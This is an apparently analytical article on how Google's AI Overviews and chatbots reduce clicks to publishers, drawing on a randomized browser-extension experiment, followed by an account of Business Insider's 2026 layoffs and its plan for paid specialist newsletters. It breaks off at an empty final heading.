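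Wikipedia carries no advertising, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that it would cost a publisher that does between $0.9 million and $3.1 million a month to lose as many visits as English Wikipedia did, about 100 million a month.

Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure, according to Southern's *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (2026). Wikipedia is also an unusual site, and AI Overviews don't hurt every site. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite work by Zhang and colleagues, who found more comments and commenters in Reddit communities after AI Overviews arrived. Reddit had less to lose because its pages seldom topped the ordinary search results, and more to gain because Google's summaries link to it very often.

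### Hiding AI Overviews at random

Something else could still have affected English-speaking readers in mid-2024. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) avoids this problem by using random assignment, and provides the strongest evidence so far on how AI Overviews affect clicks.

The two researchers recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, on a desktop computer. The researchers had planned for about 1,500 people, according to their registration of the study, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, but ended up with 1,065. They excluded 19 people who rated search results for Google.

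Each participant installed a browser extension that randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The first group, of 396 people, used Google as usual. For the second group, of 374, the extension removed every AI Overview before it appeared and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the third group, of 295, to AI Mode. The extension recorded everyone's searches and clicks for two weeks between 7 January and 10 February 2026. More than 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure whether there had been one.

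The extension also recorded when it had hidden an AI Overview, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the two groups on searches for which Google had meant to show a summary. All other searches served as a check, because both groups saw the same pages and should have behaved alike.

The study hid AI Overviews from some people and not from others. On searches that had no AI Overview to hide, the groups clicked about equally often. When there was one, people who saw it made 0.37 clicks per search to outside websites, and people who didn't see it made 0.62, according to PPC Land's description of the study's revised June 2026 version. AI Overviews therefore reduced clicks by 39.8%, compared with 38% in the first draft. They also raised the share of searches that ended without a visit to an outside site from 54% to 73%.

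In the April draft, people without AI Overviews made 7.6 more clicks on the affected searches over the two weeks than people with them, who made about 16. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Its exact size is less certain, with a margin of error from roughly 3.6 to 11.5 extra clicks.

The experiment also helps show how much the type of search affected Pew's comparison. In Agarwal and Sen's first draft, the group that used Google normally made 0.38 clicks per search with an AI Overview and 0.63 per search without one, a gap of 40%. When they hid the summaries at random, the gap was 38%. The type of search explained very little of the difference, at least in this sample, so Pew's simple comparison may have been closer to the causal effect than Pew could claim.

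Google showed AI Overviews on about 42% of the participants' searches, so a 38% loss of clicks on those searches should mean a loss of about 16% across all searches (42% of 38%). The measured difference was 19% (0.52 clicks against 0.64), which includes a small and statistically insignificant difference on searches without AI Overviews.

Agarwal and Sen found that the losses fell mainly on sites that ranked well. When an AI Overview appeared at the top of the page, clicks on the first ordinary result dropped from 0.23 per search to 0.12. They found no effect when the overview appeared further down. But Google decides where to place the overview, so the two groups of searches may differ in other ways.

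In AI Mode, people made 0.36 clicks per search or conversation, about 30% fewer than people using Google normally. This figure is weaker evidence because many participants disliked AI Mode enough to uninstall the extension or find a way around it. Those who stayed rated their satisfaction at 2.9 out of 5, compared with 4.0 in the other two groups.

The experiment lasted only two weeks, did not cover phones, and recruited people willing to be tracked for money. Agarwal and Sen also counted clicks to all outside websites together, so a news site's loss on the affected searches could have been larger or smaller than 40%.

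### Google's reply

Google disputes the claim that its AI answers take visits from websites. In a reply to Pew, which Pixel Envy quotes, it told Search Engine Journal that it had "not observed significant drops in aggregate web traffic". In August 2025 it published a post titled "AI in Search is driving more queries and higher-quality clicks". By higher quality, Google means that people who click after reading a summary stay longer and are more likely to buy.

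The claim about quality matters because losing only worthless visits would do a publisher little harm. Agarwal and Sen tested it in their revised paper by measuring how often people went straight back to Google after a click, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. Southern (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* that they found no measurable difference between the groups. The visits that AI Overviews prevented seem to have been about as good as the ones that remained. The three measures don't cover purchases or subscriptions, though, so Google might still be right about sales.

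The experiment was too imprecise to show whether AI Overviews make people search more. Participants who saw them made about five more searches over the two weeks than those who didn't, on an average of 98, but the margin of error runs from 12 fewer to 22 more. Google reports an increase of more than 10% on the kinds of searches that show AI Overviews, which fits within that range. But if people search 10% more and click 38% less each time, total clicks on those searches still fall by about a third.

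The argument about aggregate traffic is the hardest to check, because only Google has the data. It could be true even if news sites lose much of their traffic, since the total also includes Reddit, shops, government sites and all other sites. The total could also stay level because growth in internet use offsets the clicks lost to AI answers.

In June 2026, Google announced reports that show site owners how often its AI features display links to their pages (Google, *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console*, 2026). The reports left out clicks until 1 December, when Google added clicks and click-through rates for AI Overviews and AI Mode (Southern, *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*, 2026).

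*Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that some site owners' first results showed lower click-through rates in the AI features than in ordinary search, while others showed the same or higher rates. Wilson-Beales, who advises publishers, found that the AI features in search supplied a noticeable minority of a typical site's clicks from Google. In Discover, AI features accounted for a large part of most publishers' visibility but a much smaller part of their clicks.

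Some AI Overviews contain a box of news headlines called Top Stories, and Wilson-Beales also notes that Google has not explained whether the new figures count a click there as a click from an AI feature. If they do, some of the higher click rates for news sites may reflect interest in headlines rather than in the sources of a summary.

*Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that withdrew from Google's AI features to estimate how many clicks its links in AI answers brought, before Google released click counts. The site estimated that the features had supplied 21% of its clicks from Google, and clicks on its ordinary listings may have risen after it withdrew. Google could still summarize other sites' pages, so the test doesn't show what the site would gain if the summaries disappeared.

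Publishers and their allies now cite the experiment rather than their own traffic. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, argues that it refutes Google's main defence, because the summaries reduced clicks without making search measurably better for users. Radsch works at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. The claim about clicks is accurate, but the one about users is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because it depends on survey ratings of satisfaction, information quality and ease of use. Participants may have saved time without rating Google any higher.

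Links in AI answers produced only about 8% of all clicks in Agarwal and Sen's data. In an article for ProMarket, they argue that paying publishers for each citation would therefore give them some money but would not bring back the readers who might have subscribed.

### Which searches show an AI Overview

Estimates of how often Google shows an AI Overview range from about 10% to 84% of searches. Pew found AI Overviews on 18% of searches in March 2025. The Reuters Institute put the share in the United States at about 10% in January 2026, while Agarwal and Sen found them on about 42% of searches in early 2026. Aral and colleagues, cited by Agarwal and Sen, found them on 67% of a set of searches chosen by the researchers. Hu and colleagues, cited by Chapekis and colleagues, found them on 84% of searches about baby care and pregnancy.

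Much of the variation comes from whose searches the researchers counted. Pew's panel represented the American population, while the participants in the experiment were active desktop users. AI Overviews have very likely become more common since March 2025, but comparing 18% with 42% doesn't show how quickly. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) notes that Google does not publish the criteria or the list of subjects that determine when a summary appears.

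Explanations and advice are the most likely to lose clicks to AI answers. In the revised experiment, informational searches made up 71% of the total, and AI Overviews reduced clicks on them by 0.26 per search. Searches for a particular website made up 18%, and searches by people ready to do something such as buy a product made up 12%. Agarwal and Sen found no clear effect on either of those two kinds, but they had too few searches to rule one out. Somebody who asks which mattress is best for a bad back may be looking for information rather than ready to buy, so publishers' shopping advice could lose more clicks than the low figure for purchases suggests.

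According to the Reuters Institute, Google largely left hard news out of AI Overviews, perhaps because the summaries sometimes contain invented facts. The institute said publishers of lifestyle articles, weather, television listings and horoscopes were more likely to lose visits. In the summer of 2025, members of Digital Content Next also thought that breaking news was still partly safe. The smaller losses of the association's news companies are consistent with that view.

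That protection may be weakening. Wilson-Beales cites July 2026 figures from NewzDash, which tracks news in search results. When Google showed a Top Stories box for trending news topics in Britain, the box was inside an AI Overview in a sizeable minority of cases. Google was therefore summarizing at least some current news by then, although readers could still click the headlines inside the summary.

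### How many visits chatbots send

Chatbots send very few readers to publishers. The Reuters Institute put ChatGPT's audience at around 800 million people a week, yet in Chartbeat's data Google search sent news sites 500 times as many visits as ChatGPT did. With Discover included, Google sent 1,300 times as many.

Visits from chatbots have been growing quickly from almost nothing. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026), which examines one website's records, leaves out the first half of 2025 because ChatGPT sent too few visitors for a reliable comparison. Referrals from ChatGPT then grew across the whole web, so a site's own efforts may not be the reason its chatbot traffic has doubled.

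Growth at that rate still doesn't replace the traffic publishers lost. In late 2025, the sites in Chartbeat's data received 500 visits from Google search for every visit from ChatGPT. If the 33% fall applied evenly, they had lost about 250 Google visits for each ChatGPT visit, so ChatGPT made up for roughly 0.4% of the loss. If its referrals had grown tenfold since then, they would make up for about 4%.

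Neither Pew's study nor the experiment on AI Overviews was designed to detect questions that people ask a chatbot instead of a search engine. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research by Padilla and colleagues (2025), who found that people used traditional search less and visited smaller websites less after they started using chatbots. They also cite Lyu and colleagues (2025), who studied Wikipedia after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Among recently created, popular articles, those most similar to what ChatGPT would write lost more readers than the others.

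## Business Insider in 2026: a new chief executive and three rounds of cuts

None of this research measured Business Insider, and the company's account of its traffic changed sharply during 2026. In March, Peng told staff that visits were up on a year earlier. By September, Peng had left, and the new chief executive was telling employees that the part of the business that depended on traffic had declined.

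### May: ten newsroom jobs

The year's first round of cuts came on a Thursday in May, when editor-in-chief Jamie Heller wrote to employees that some colleagues in the American newsroom would be leaving and that those affected would be told within 15 minutes. The Insider Union put the number at ten, according to TheWrap's *Business Insider Hit With Layoffs for 4th Year in a Row*.

Heller said the newsroom wanted to be indispensable to its "core loyal audience", so it would scale back in a few places, including legal affairs, and keep investing in others, such as the workplace and markets. In the passages that TheWrap published, Heller mentioned neither traffic nor AI. Scaling back legal affairs seems odd in hindsight, because by December the company was promoting Legal AI Insider as one of its "franchises", its word for branded products led by named journalists. Perhaps Heller wanted to drop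 general legal news and keep the part that professionals might pay for.

Reports disagree about how large this round was. *Business Insider to cut nearly half of staff in Singapore* (Lim, 2026) cites Reuters for a cut in May of 5% of the workforce. Ben Mullin, a media reporter at the *New York Times*, had heard at the time that it would affect less than 5% of the newsroom, and his figure fits the earlier job losses better. Ten people would be 5% of the workforce only if Business Insider had 200 employees. *Why Business Insider is axing 100-plus staff and who is leaving* (Ponsford, 2025) reports that the 21% cut of May 2025 eliminated at least 100 jobs, which implies at least 475 employees before that cut and 375 after it. Ten out of 375 is less than 3%. A 5% cut across the whole company would have required about nine more people to leave from other departments, but Heller and the union spoke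 only of the newsroom.

The union complained that management had again chosen layoffs over working with it, and said it would fight for voluntary buyouts. The two sides were already negotiating a new contract, and were still doing so when the December cuts came.

### June to September: Baesler takes over

Peng stepped down at the end of June. Christian Baesler, who had been advising Axel Springer, became interim chief executive, and the company made his appointment permanent on 4 August (Knapp, 2026, *Business Insider Cements Christian Baesler as CEO*). Baesler told Axios that he wanted to launch subscription products in areas where the company's reporting had an edge. In another statement that day, he said Business Insider had one of the "largest and youngest" audiences in business journalism and a huge opportunity to earn more from it.

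Five weeks later, on 10 September, Baesler cut the product and technology team. In a memo included in *Two execs out in Business Insider reorganization* (Roush, 2026), he wrote that "the traffic-driven part of our business has declined" and that the team's size had to reflect the business the company was building. He did not say how many people would leave. Executives Harry Hope and Jeff Rabb were leaving, and Aleksey Baksheyev would take charge of product and technology as a single team on 14 September.

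Baesler also moved resources away from P2, a multi-year project to develop new products and sources of revenue beyond the main site. This is somewhat at odds with the reason he gave for the cut, since a company whose income from traffic is falling would normally want to develop other income. Baesler wrote that the company had learned a lot from P2. Executives often say this about projects that haven't paid off, so P2 may have earned too little to justify its cost.

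On 16 September Baesler spoke to the whole staff at the New York office. Status obtained a recording, and Korach (2026), in *Business Insider's Traffic Tumult*, described him as warning that the traffic-driven model was collapsing. Baesler's words were milder in the parts Korach quotes. He called it "definitely a challenging time" and spoke of the company's "transition from that traffic-based model", though he also said it was essential to act with urgency. He gave staff internal figures on search traffic and subscriptions, so they knew about the problem in some detail 11 weeks before the December cuts.

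This is hard to reconcile with Peng's cheerful memos of January and March, but both executives could have been right. Visits may have dropped after March, or the total may have held up while fewer came from search, once the site's main source of readers. Peng was also counting visits, while Baesler's September memo was about the business, and income can fall even when visits don't.

### The announcements of 2 December

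Baesler announced the largest cut of the year in two memos, and Heller sent one in between. Roush published all three. In the first, Baesler told staff that the company was making significant changes to its organization and becoming smaller, and that the colleagues leaving that day already knew. He gave no percentage, and his only explanation was that the leadership team had been working out a plan since June. Heller then sent a short memo announcing a newsroom restructuring that affected "many talented journalists". Later in the day, Baesler sent a long second memo that gave the reasons for the cut and the plan.

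A company spokesperson confirmed the figure of about 25% to Katz. Reuters reported it the same day, and other outlets picked it up from Reuters. *Business Insider baut rund 25 % der Stellen ab* (Dobler, 2026), published on the German site Dr. Web, credited Reuters for the figure.

The spokesperson also told Katz that the newsroom was losing a smaller share of its jobs than other departments, but declined to give figures for each. If the newsroom lost less than a quarter, the rest of the company must have lost more than a quarter. For example, if the newsroom made up half the staff and lost 20% of its people, the other half would have lost 30%. Advertising, marketing, product and other staff were evidently cut more heavily, though readers are most likely to notice the missing reporters.

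The newsroom losses included senior people. Talking Biz News reported that an executive editor was among those leaving, a day before *Business Insider union says layoffs are illegal* (Roush, 2026) appeared. Korach (2026) wrote in *Business Insider’s Great Contraction* that the restructuring affected virtually every part of the company, from the newsroom to the commercial department. At a tense staff meeting on the day of the announcement, Baesler told a correspondent that he was "reorganizing the whole company" and had not singled out any team or role.

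Business Insider did not publish the number of jobs behind the 25%, and some of the cuts were not yet final. In Britain the company had only proposed changes, and Business Quarter's *Business Insider plans substantial workforce reductions* (2026) described a separate consultation there. Employers in Britain normally have to consult staff before making redundancies final, so the outcome may differ from the proposal. In the United States, Baesler wrote that the company and the union would "work through the appropriate next steps together", while union members at the staff meeting called the layoffs illegal. It isn't clear whether the 25% includes the British proposals or every union job on the list.

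The clearest local figure comes from Singapore, where Business Insider has its only office outside the United States and Britain. Lim counted nine employees there on LinkedIn, and the bureau chief, Meghan Morris, confirmed the count. Morris wrote that the layoffs had "claimed nearly half" of the bureau, presumably four people. She described those laid off as reporters and editors who had driven traffic, won awards and "pivoted on a dime". The company declined to tell Lim how many people it had laid off in Singapore, whether they had advance notice, or why it had chosen them.

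Four people are too few to infer a policy from, since one job more or fewer would change the percentage by 11 points. Still, the Singapore bureau lost a much larger share of its jobs than the newsroom as a whole, which lost under a quarter.

### What Baesler gave as the reasons

In two short paragraphs of the second memo, under the heading "Why we are changing", Baesler wrote that the environment that built the company had changed. He said that search and social platforms "send less reliable traffic" and that AI answers more questions directly. He didn't rank these three factors or give figures for any of them.

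Baesler most likely used "less reliable" to mean that visits had become both fewer and harder to predict. He had written in September that the traffic-driven business had declined, and Peng had complained in early 2024 that Google's traffic was "especially volatile". Such swings are a problem even when traffic is not falling overall, because the company has to pay the same salaries every month.

Baesler mentioned both search and AI but did not write that AI answers are why search sends fewer readers. Most people will read it that way, and they are probably partly right. AI Overviews reduce clicks on search results, so some lost visits count as both search and AI losses. Visits lost to a change in Google's rankings count only as search losses, and visits lost to ChatGPT count only as AI losses. Without numbers, one can't divide the loss between search and AI, and adding the two together would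 count some visits twice.

Facebook retreated from news before AI Overviews launched, so whatever social traffic Business Insider had lost by 2024 was not lost to AI answers.

In the second paragraph, Baesler wrote that the old model "was built on reach alone" and that the company now also had to be essential to specific audiences. Peng had reached nearly the same conclusion in November 2023, before AI Overviews launched. Baesler also described business news as divided between established newsrooms with a distant relationship to their readers and "insiders with loyal followings but no newsroom behind them". Independent writers who sell newsletters to investors or advertising executives would threaten Business Insider's subscriptions even if Google had never introduced AI Overviews.

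In the two paragraphs explaining the cuts, Baesler didn't mention revenue, profit or the advertising market, which Peng had blamed in 2023. He also didn't mention the company's own decisions, such as the strict paywall that Darcy thought had driven readers away. A new chief executive explaining layoffs has an incentive to blame outside causes, such as Google's actions. His explanation may still be true, and he had little reason to protect a predecessor's record. But he listed pressures on the whole industry, most of which almost any large news site could have cited that year.

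The second memo also mentions AI as part of the company's plan, rather than as a reason for the cuts. *Business Insider to cut a quarter of staff* (Tilo, 2026) quotes Baesler as saying that the product and engineering teams would "move to an AI-native way of working". This raises the possibility that the company expects AI tools to do some of the work of the people who left, especially as it had already shrunk those teams in September and departments outside the newsroom lost more jobs in December. Baesler didn't claim this, and there is no evidence yet of who or what has taken over their tasks.

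### How the press reported the reasons

Several headlines gave AI as the only cause. The bluntest was *Business Insider сократит четверть сотрудников из-за ИИ* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, which said that Business Insider would cut a quarter of its employees "because of AI". A reader who saw only the headline could easily conclude that AI had replaced the employees. The summary underneath blamed AI for a fall in the site's traffic, but didn't mention social platforms.

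The headline on *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) was about AI answers shrinking the site's traffic, and the headline on Tilo's article was about AI hitting web traffic. Both articles then quote the sentence about search and social platforms. Stanciuc's opening is more careful than the headline. It describes traffic from search and social media falling "in the age of AI answers", without claiming that AI answers caused the fall.

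Other outlets left AI out of their headlines. Katz's headline refers to a decline in traffic, as does the summary at the top of Business Quarter's article, which later explains how AI-generated answers can reduce visits to publishers' sites. Dobler's headline mentions the job cuts and the plan to build brands around journalists, but not the traffic.

The version that names traffic is closer to what Baesler wrote. The word "decline" came from reporters, as Baesler did not use it when he gave his reasons on 2 December, but it was justified mainly by what he had said in September. The headlines that name only AI present one of three pressures as the cause. They also make the layoffs look like a sudden result of new technology, although the company had been cutting staff since before Google offered AI answers to the public.

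Business Insider neither corrected nor encouraged that impression. Lim quotes a statement from Baesler on the company's website that gave the same reasons as the memo in the same order, with search and social platforms before AI.

### Third round or eighth?

Katz called the December cuts the third round of the year. The Insider Union and the NewsGuild of New York, in a statement that Lim quotes, called them "at least the eighth" to affect the company since 2023. The two counts don't conflict, because they cover different periods. The three rounds of 2026 were in May, September and December, and three more had come in the previous three years:

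| Round | Announced size | Who the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | About 10% | US employees |
| January 2024 | 8% | Employees worldwide |
| May 2025 | About 21% | The company's staff, with separate proposals in Britain |
| May 2026 | 10 jobs | The newsroom, of which they were less than 5% |
| September 2026 | Not given in Baesler's memo | The product and technology team |
| December 2026 | About 25% | The whole workforce, with a separate process in Britain |

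That makes six rounds, two fewer than the union's figure. The difference probably comes from whose layoffs the union counted. In May 2026 it said its members had faced layoffs for the fourth time in four years, which matches the first four rows. The December statement refers to rounds "affecting the company", which is broader and includes the September cut to product and technology. It may also include smaller business-side cuts that got little or no coverage, or count the British processes separately. Public reports support a count of six, but eight is plausible.

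### How much smaller the company has become

The four rounds with a company-wide or nearly company-wide percentage allow a rough sum. If each cut left the rest of the staff in place and nobody joined or left in between, the share remaining would be:

0.90 × 0.92 × 0.79 × 0.75 ≈ 0.49

For every 100 people who worked at Business Insider in early 2023, about 49 would still have a job there after December 2026. This figure comes from multiplying the share of staff kept in each round, because each later cut applied to a staff that earlier rounds had already reduced. Adding the four percentage cuts gives 64%, which overstates the loss.

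The first factor is too low, because the April 2023 round excluded international staff and a strike reportedly saved some of the American jobs. Leaving that round out gives 0.92 × 0.79 × 0.75, or about 0.55, so the correct figure for these four rounds is between 49% and 55%. The last two factors are also somewhat uncertain, because the company handled British jobs separately in both 2025 and 2026, and it is unclear from TheWrap's account of the 2025 memo whether the 21% included them.

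The sum also omits staffing changes between the big rounds. The ten jobs cut in May 2026, the September cut and any resignations that left jobs unfilled would lower the result a little. Hiring would raise it, perhaps by more. A company that lays off a tenth of its staff in January can have nearly as many employees as before by December, in different jobs. Peng promised in 2025 to recruit for the events business and for the coverage subscribers liked best, and Heller was still investing in some subjects while cutting others.

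The few known headcounts leave Business Insider's size after the December cut very uncertain. The company had about 950 employees in April 2023, and 49% of that is about 465. Ponsford's figure for 2025 suggests a smaller company. He reported that the 21% cut affected "at least" 100 people. If it affected only just over 100, about 375 remained, and the December cut would have reduced them to about 280. But the 2023 headcount would imply a 21% cut of about 165 people, which is also consistent with his report.

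On the same two assumptions, about 95 to 155 people lost their jobs in the December round. The lower end is perhaps more likely, since the higher end doesn't account for the two earlier rounds of 2026 or any unannounced decline in staff.

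## The plan for a smaller company

Baesler wants Business Insider to depend much less on traffic from Google and Facebook, whether it has about 280 people left or closer to 465. In his second December memo, he described a two-part newsroom, specialist publications built around named journalists, and a new group of executives to sell those publications.

### Depth and Reach

Heller stays as editor-in-chief and gets two deputies. Tracy Connor leads Depth, which runs the franchises for readers who follow a subject for their work. Steve Russolillo leads Reach, which publishes breaking news, personal essays and first-person stories about "life decisions big and small" for everybody else.

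Korach describes Reach as a funnel for the premium subscriptions. A reader comes to the site for a free essay about quitting a job, signs up for a newsletter, and some months later pays for a subscription. In the memo that Roush published, Baesler wrote that Reach also "brings in meaningful revenue", so the company still needs the advertising it sells beside those essays.

Besides working on the franchises, Depth's staff will keep covering careers, leadership, the economy and several other subjects for ordinary subscribers, who pay less than the professionals Baesler hopes to attract. Baesler wants to put the long video documentaries, which belong to neither side, on more platforms, including free, ad-supported streaming channels, and to find more sponsors for them.

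### Three of the franchises

Business Insider has launched seven franchises in addition to its daily newsletter, BI Today. They cover AI, marketing, hedge funds, AI in the legal profession, financial markets, small business and venture capital. They are partly a reorganization of existing coverage rather than seven new teams. In August, when there were four, Baesler said that creating a franchise partly meant combining existing coverage and adding a lead journalist, according to Tobitt's *Non-website audience is focus of revenue growth for new Business Insider CEO*. For example, the markets newsletter First Trade was to become part of Markets Insider.

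CMO Insider, for chief marketing officers, has the longest record. It began on 4 March 2026 as a Wednesday newsletter by the senior correspondent Lara O'Reilly, with daily issues planned for Cannes Lions, the advertising industry's festival (Roush (2026), in *Business Insider launching CMO Insider newsletter*). By August it had a video podcast and its own coverage on the website, and by December it had a second lead journalist, Lucia Moses. Its most valuable customers are probably sponsors. Companies that sell to marketing chiefs will pay to meet them, and Business Insider held a CMO Insider Breakfast with sponsors such as PayPal and LinkedIn. Baesler told Tobitt that the franchise helped bring in four times as much sponsorship at Cannes as the year before, but he didn't give the amount, so the total may still be small.

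Hedge Fund Insider is a paid newsletter. *Business Insider starting hedge fund newsletter* (Roush, 2026) reports that Bradley Saacks, who used to cover mutual funds for a *Financial Times* trade publication, sent subscribers the first issue on 20 November. The layoffs came 12 days later. Saacks has broken news about Citadel and Elliott Management, two of the biggest funds. Subscribers probably work at such funds, invest in them or sell them services, and many can charge the subscription to their employer. Other outlets will soon repeat his news, so subscribers are paying to get it early and to read his judgement of what it means.

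VC Insider covers the investors who finance start-ups. Its two leads are Ben Bergman and Katie Roof. The company made Bergman chief correspondent in September, and he often appears on CNN and at industry events (Roush (2026), in *Business Insider promotes Bergman to chief correspondent*). The Information's *Newsletters* lists Roof as a writer of Dealmaker, a rival newsletter on the same subject. The obvious buyers are investors, founders, and the banks and law firms that want them as clients.

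Those buyers already have several publications to choose from. Besides Dealmaker, they can read Newcomer, which the reporter Eric Newcomer started after leaving Bloomberg in 2020. It also runs conferences. At Fortune, Allie Garfinkle writes the weekday newsletter Term Sheet, hosts its podcast and co-chairs a conference series. Baesler wants his lead journalists to do almost exactly the same job.

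### What the company will sell, and who will sell it

Baesler wants to sell sponsors packages, such as a video series with a newsletter and an event, instead of selling mainly space on web pages. He ran the entertainment publisher Complex and was then chief operating officer of BuzzFeed, and both companies sold advertising this way. In August he told Tobitt that he wanted most of Business Insider's advertising sales to come from outside the website within a year.

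The company could meet that target without earning more, so total advertising sales are a better test of the plan than the share from outside the website. Suppose it sells $40 million of advertising on the website and $20 million elsewhere. If website sales fall to $19 million and nothing else changes, more than half of the money will come from outside the website, but total sales will have fallen by $21 million.

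Baesler also said that nobody had yet made money "in any meaningful way" from the audience outside the website, including more than ten million YouTube subscribers. His December memo gives a figure of 38 million, which probably covers a different set of channels and may count a person once for each channel they follow.

Johanna Mayer-Jones, who built advertising businesses at the *Washington Post*, the *Atlantic* and the *Wall Street Journal*, will join as president in January 2027 and run advertising, marketing, events and video. Anthony DeMaio, who keeps brand partnerships, and Ken Blom, formerly of BuzzFeed, will report to her. Blom will be head of growth, responsible for revenue strategy and what remains of the commerce business. Lars Kahl, a senior executive, is moving to another job at Axel Springer. David Döpfner, a son of Axel Springer's chief executive, will lead subscriptions, strategy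 and operations, according to Stanciuc.

Döpfner's most urgent task is to launch a premium subscription tier, planned for the first quarter of 2027, with scoops, features and analysis on technology, media and finance. Baesler gave no price when he announced it. He had told Tobitt in August that the existing subscription was priced for consumers and that professionals would pay much more for reporting they couldn't get elsewhere. By then the site had a "dynamic" paywall, which blocks articles based on a reader's behavior, so the company has evidently resumed charging for some of what it made free in November 2025.

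### How many subscribers replace the lost visits

If subscriptions have to make up for lost visits, the simplest estimate is:

subscribers needed = lost visits × revenue per visit ÷ yearly price

In another invented example, a site that loses 100 million visits a year, each worth three cents, loses $3 million in annual revenue. It would need 15,000 subscribers paying $200 a year to replace that money. Each subscriber replaces nearly 6,700 visits, which is why publishers find subscriptions so attractive.

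But the company doesn't keep the whole $200. Card fees, customer service and extra staff for the subscriber newsletters might take $50. The company also has to replace subscribers who cancel, through advertisements and trial offers. If 30% cancel each year and each replacement costs $100, that takes another $30 per subscriber. A lead journalist who gets a tenth of the price takes $20 more.

| Costs included | Income left per subscriber | Subscribers needed |
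|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | 15,000 |
| Serving the subscriber ($50) | $150 | 20,000 |
| Replacing the 30% who cancel ($30) | $120 | 25,000 |
| The lead journalist's share ($20) | $100 | 30,000 |

Once ordinary costs are included, the company needs twice as many subscribers. It also has to find 9,000 new ones every year to stay at 30,000. Existing customers who upgrade help less than they appear to, because somebody who already pays $100 and moves to the $200 tier brings in only $100 more, before any costs.

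Business Insider's actual loss of visits is larger than the one in the example. Tobitt reported that visits to the site from the United States more than halved in two years, to 30.9 million in June 2026. If June was typical, the site now gets at least 370 million fewer American visits a year. At the invented three cents a visit, those visits would have earned about $11 million. The company would need roughly 56,000 subscribers at $200 each to replace that, or 111,000 after the costs in the table. It had about 200,000 subscribers of all kinds in early 2020, so these numbers aren't absurd, but those subscribers paid consumer prices for a much broader publication.

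At a higher price of $1,000 a year, with $800 per subscriber left after costs, the company would need only about 14,000 subscribers. But far fewer people would pay that much, and they would expect something they could use at work every week.

### How similar publications have done

The technology magazine *Wired* has more than 500,000 paying subscribers and is adding a forum-style app to help keep them (Tobitt (2026), in *Wired launching forum-style app as added subscriber benefit*). Because *Wired* sells one well-known title to a general audience, it is a better guide to how Business Insider's ordinary subscription might do than to how a newsletter about hedge funds might do.

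Newsletters usually have far fewer subscribers. *Newsletter focus spells success for news digest brand The Knowledge* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that The Knowledge, a British news digest from the founder of *The Week*, has 13,000 paying subscribers. That would be a success for a small company, but Business Insider would need several newsletters of that size, each priced at $200 a year, to replace the loss estimated above. Its earlier product for professionals, BI Intelligence, had only about 5,000 subscribers in 2016.

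Rowan Cheung's newsletter about AI has done much better. *He bootstrapped his newsletter to eight-figure revenue* (Perez-Gonzalez, 2026) reports that it grew from a series of viral tweets to around two dozen employees in three and a half years. Eight-figure revenue means at least $10 million, or more than $400,000 per employee. This shows that there is money in AI Insider's subject, but also that the competition is strong. Cheung also never had to support a general newsroom while the newsletter grew. Founder profiles are a biased sample too, because newsletters that close rarely get profiled.

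The Information may be the most useful comparison for the premium tier. It offers newsletters on particular subjects, at least one of them for subscribers only, and a higher-tier Pro product. The menu on The Information's *Musk Restructures xAI Team Amid Senior Departures, SpaceX Merger* lists databases of AI chips and data centres, company organization charts and a tracker of stock market listings. A professional might consult these every week, and a database is harder for a rival to copy than a scoop. Baesler has so far promised scoops, features and insight, but nothing of this kind. Axel Springer also owns Politico, which can advise Business Insider on professional subscriptions.

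### Finding readers without search

Even if the company relies less on Google, it still needs new readers, because it has to replace 9,000 subscribers a year. Baesler told Tobitt that Google was still a "meaningful source of traffic", which the company would exploit "as long as it exists", and that the website remained "a great funnel" for subscriptions and newsletters.

He also plans to rely on the audience the company already has elsewhere. The most promising part is probably BI Today, which had more than a million subscribers in August, because the company can write to them without going through a platform. If 1% of a million bought the premium tier at $200, the company would gain 10,000 premium subscribers and $2 million a year. Followers on YouTube and LinkedIn are less secure because those companies can change what they recommend, as Facebook did, and Business Insider would then lose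 another audience it reaches through someone else's platform.

Reach may not bring in the right readers, either. Someone who enjoys an essay about moving to Portugal seldom wants to pay for hedge fund news, and a fund manager is more likely to hear of Saacks from a colleague who forwards his newsletter. If so, the premium tier may need Reach less than the word "funnel" suggests, and Reach will have to cover its costs with advertising. It will have to do so without some of the people who were good at finding readers, including those laid off in Singapore.

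### Keeping the journalists

The more readers subscribe for one journalist, the more Business Insider loses if that journalist leaves. Jeremy Berke, for example, left in late 2022 to start the cannabis newsletter Cultivated Daily and now sells memberships at $12.50 a month or $100 a year (Roush (2026), in *Cannabis newsletter starts charging memberships*). Other employers also compete for its reporters. Allie Kelly, who covered the economy, left in October 2026 for a new publication at Morning Brew (Talking Biz News (2026), in *Morning Brew hires Kelly as reporter for new publication*). Axel Springer owns both Business Insider and Morning Brew, so Kelly stayed with the same parent company.

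Baesler's answer is a model, planned for 2027, that would let lead journalists "share in the value their franchise generates". He did not say whether value means revenue or profit, how large the share will be, or what happens to it when somebody leaves. The size of the share will affect whether journalists stay. Suppose a franchise has 3,000 subscribers paying $200 each, and its lead journalist gets 10% of that $600,000, or $60,000, on top of a salary. A journalist who left and took a third of the subscribers would collect $200,000 before costs, but would give up the salary. The most successful leads, whose departure would hurt the company most, would have the strongest reason to leave.

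Leaving is harder than this makes it look. Berke's newsletter was nearly four years old when he began charging for it, and he wants the money to hire more journalists. Newcomer lists only two full-time employees. A reporter at Business Insider has editors, lawyers and people who sell the sponsorships, and Baesler is surely right that this is worth something. The company has also protected itself a little by naming the franchises after subjects instead of people. If O'Reilly left, Moses could continue CMO Insider. VC Insider is the only other franchise with two leads, so the remaining five each depend on one person.

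### Narrowing the site again

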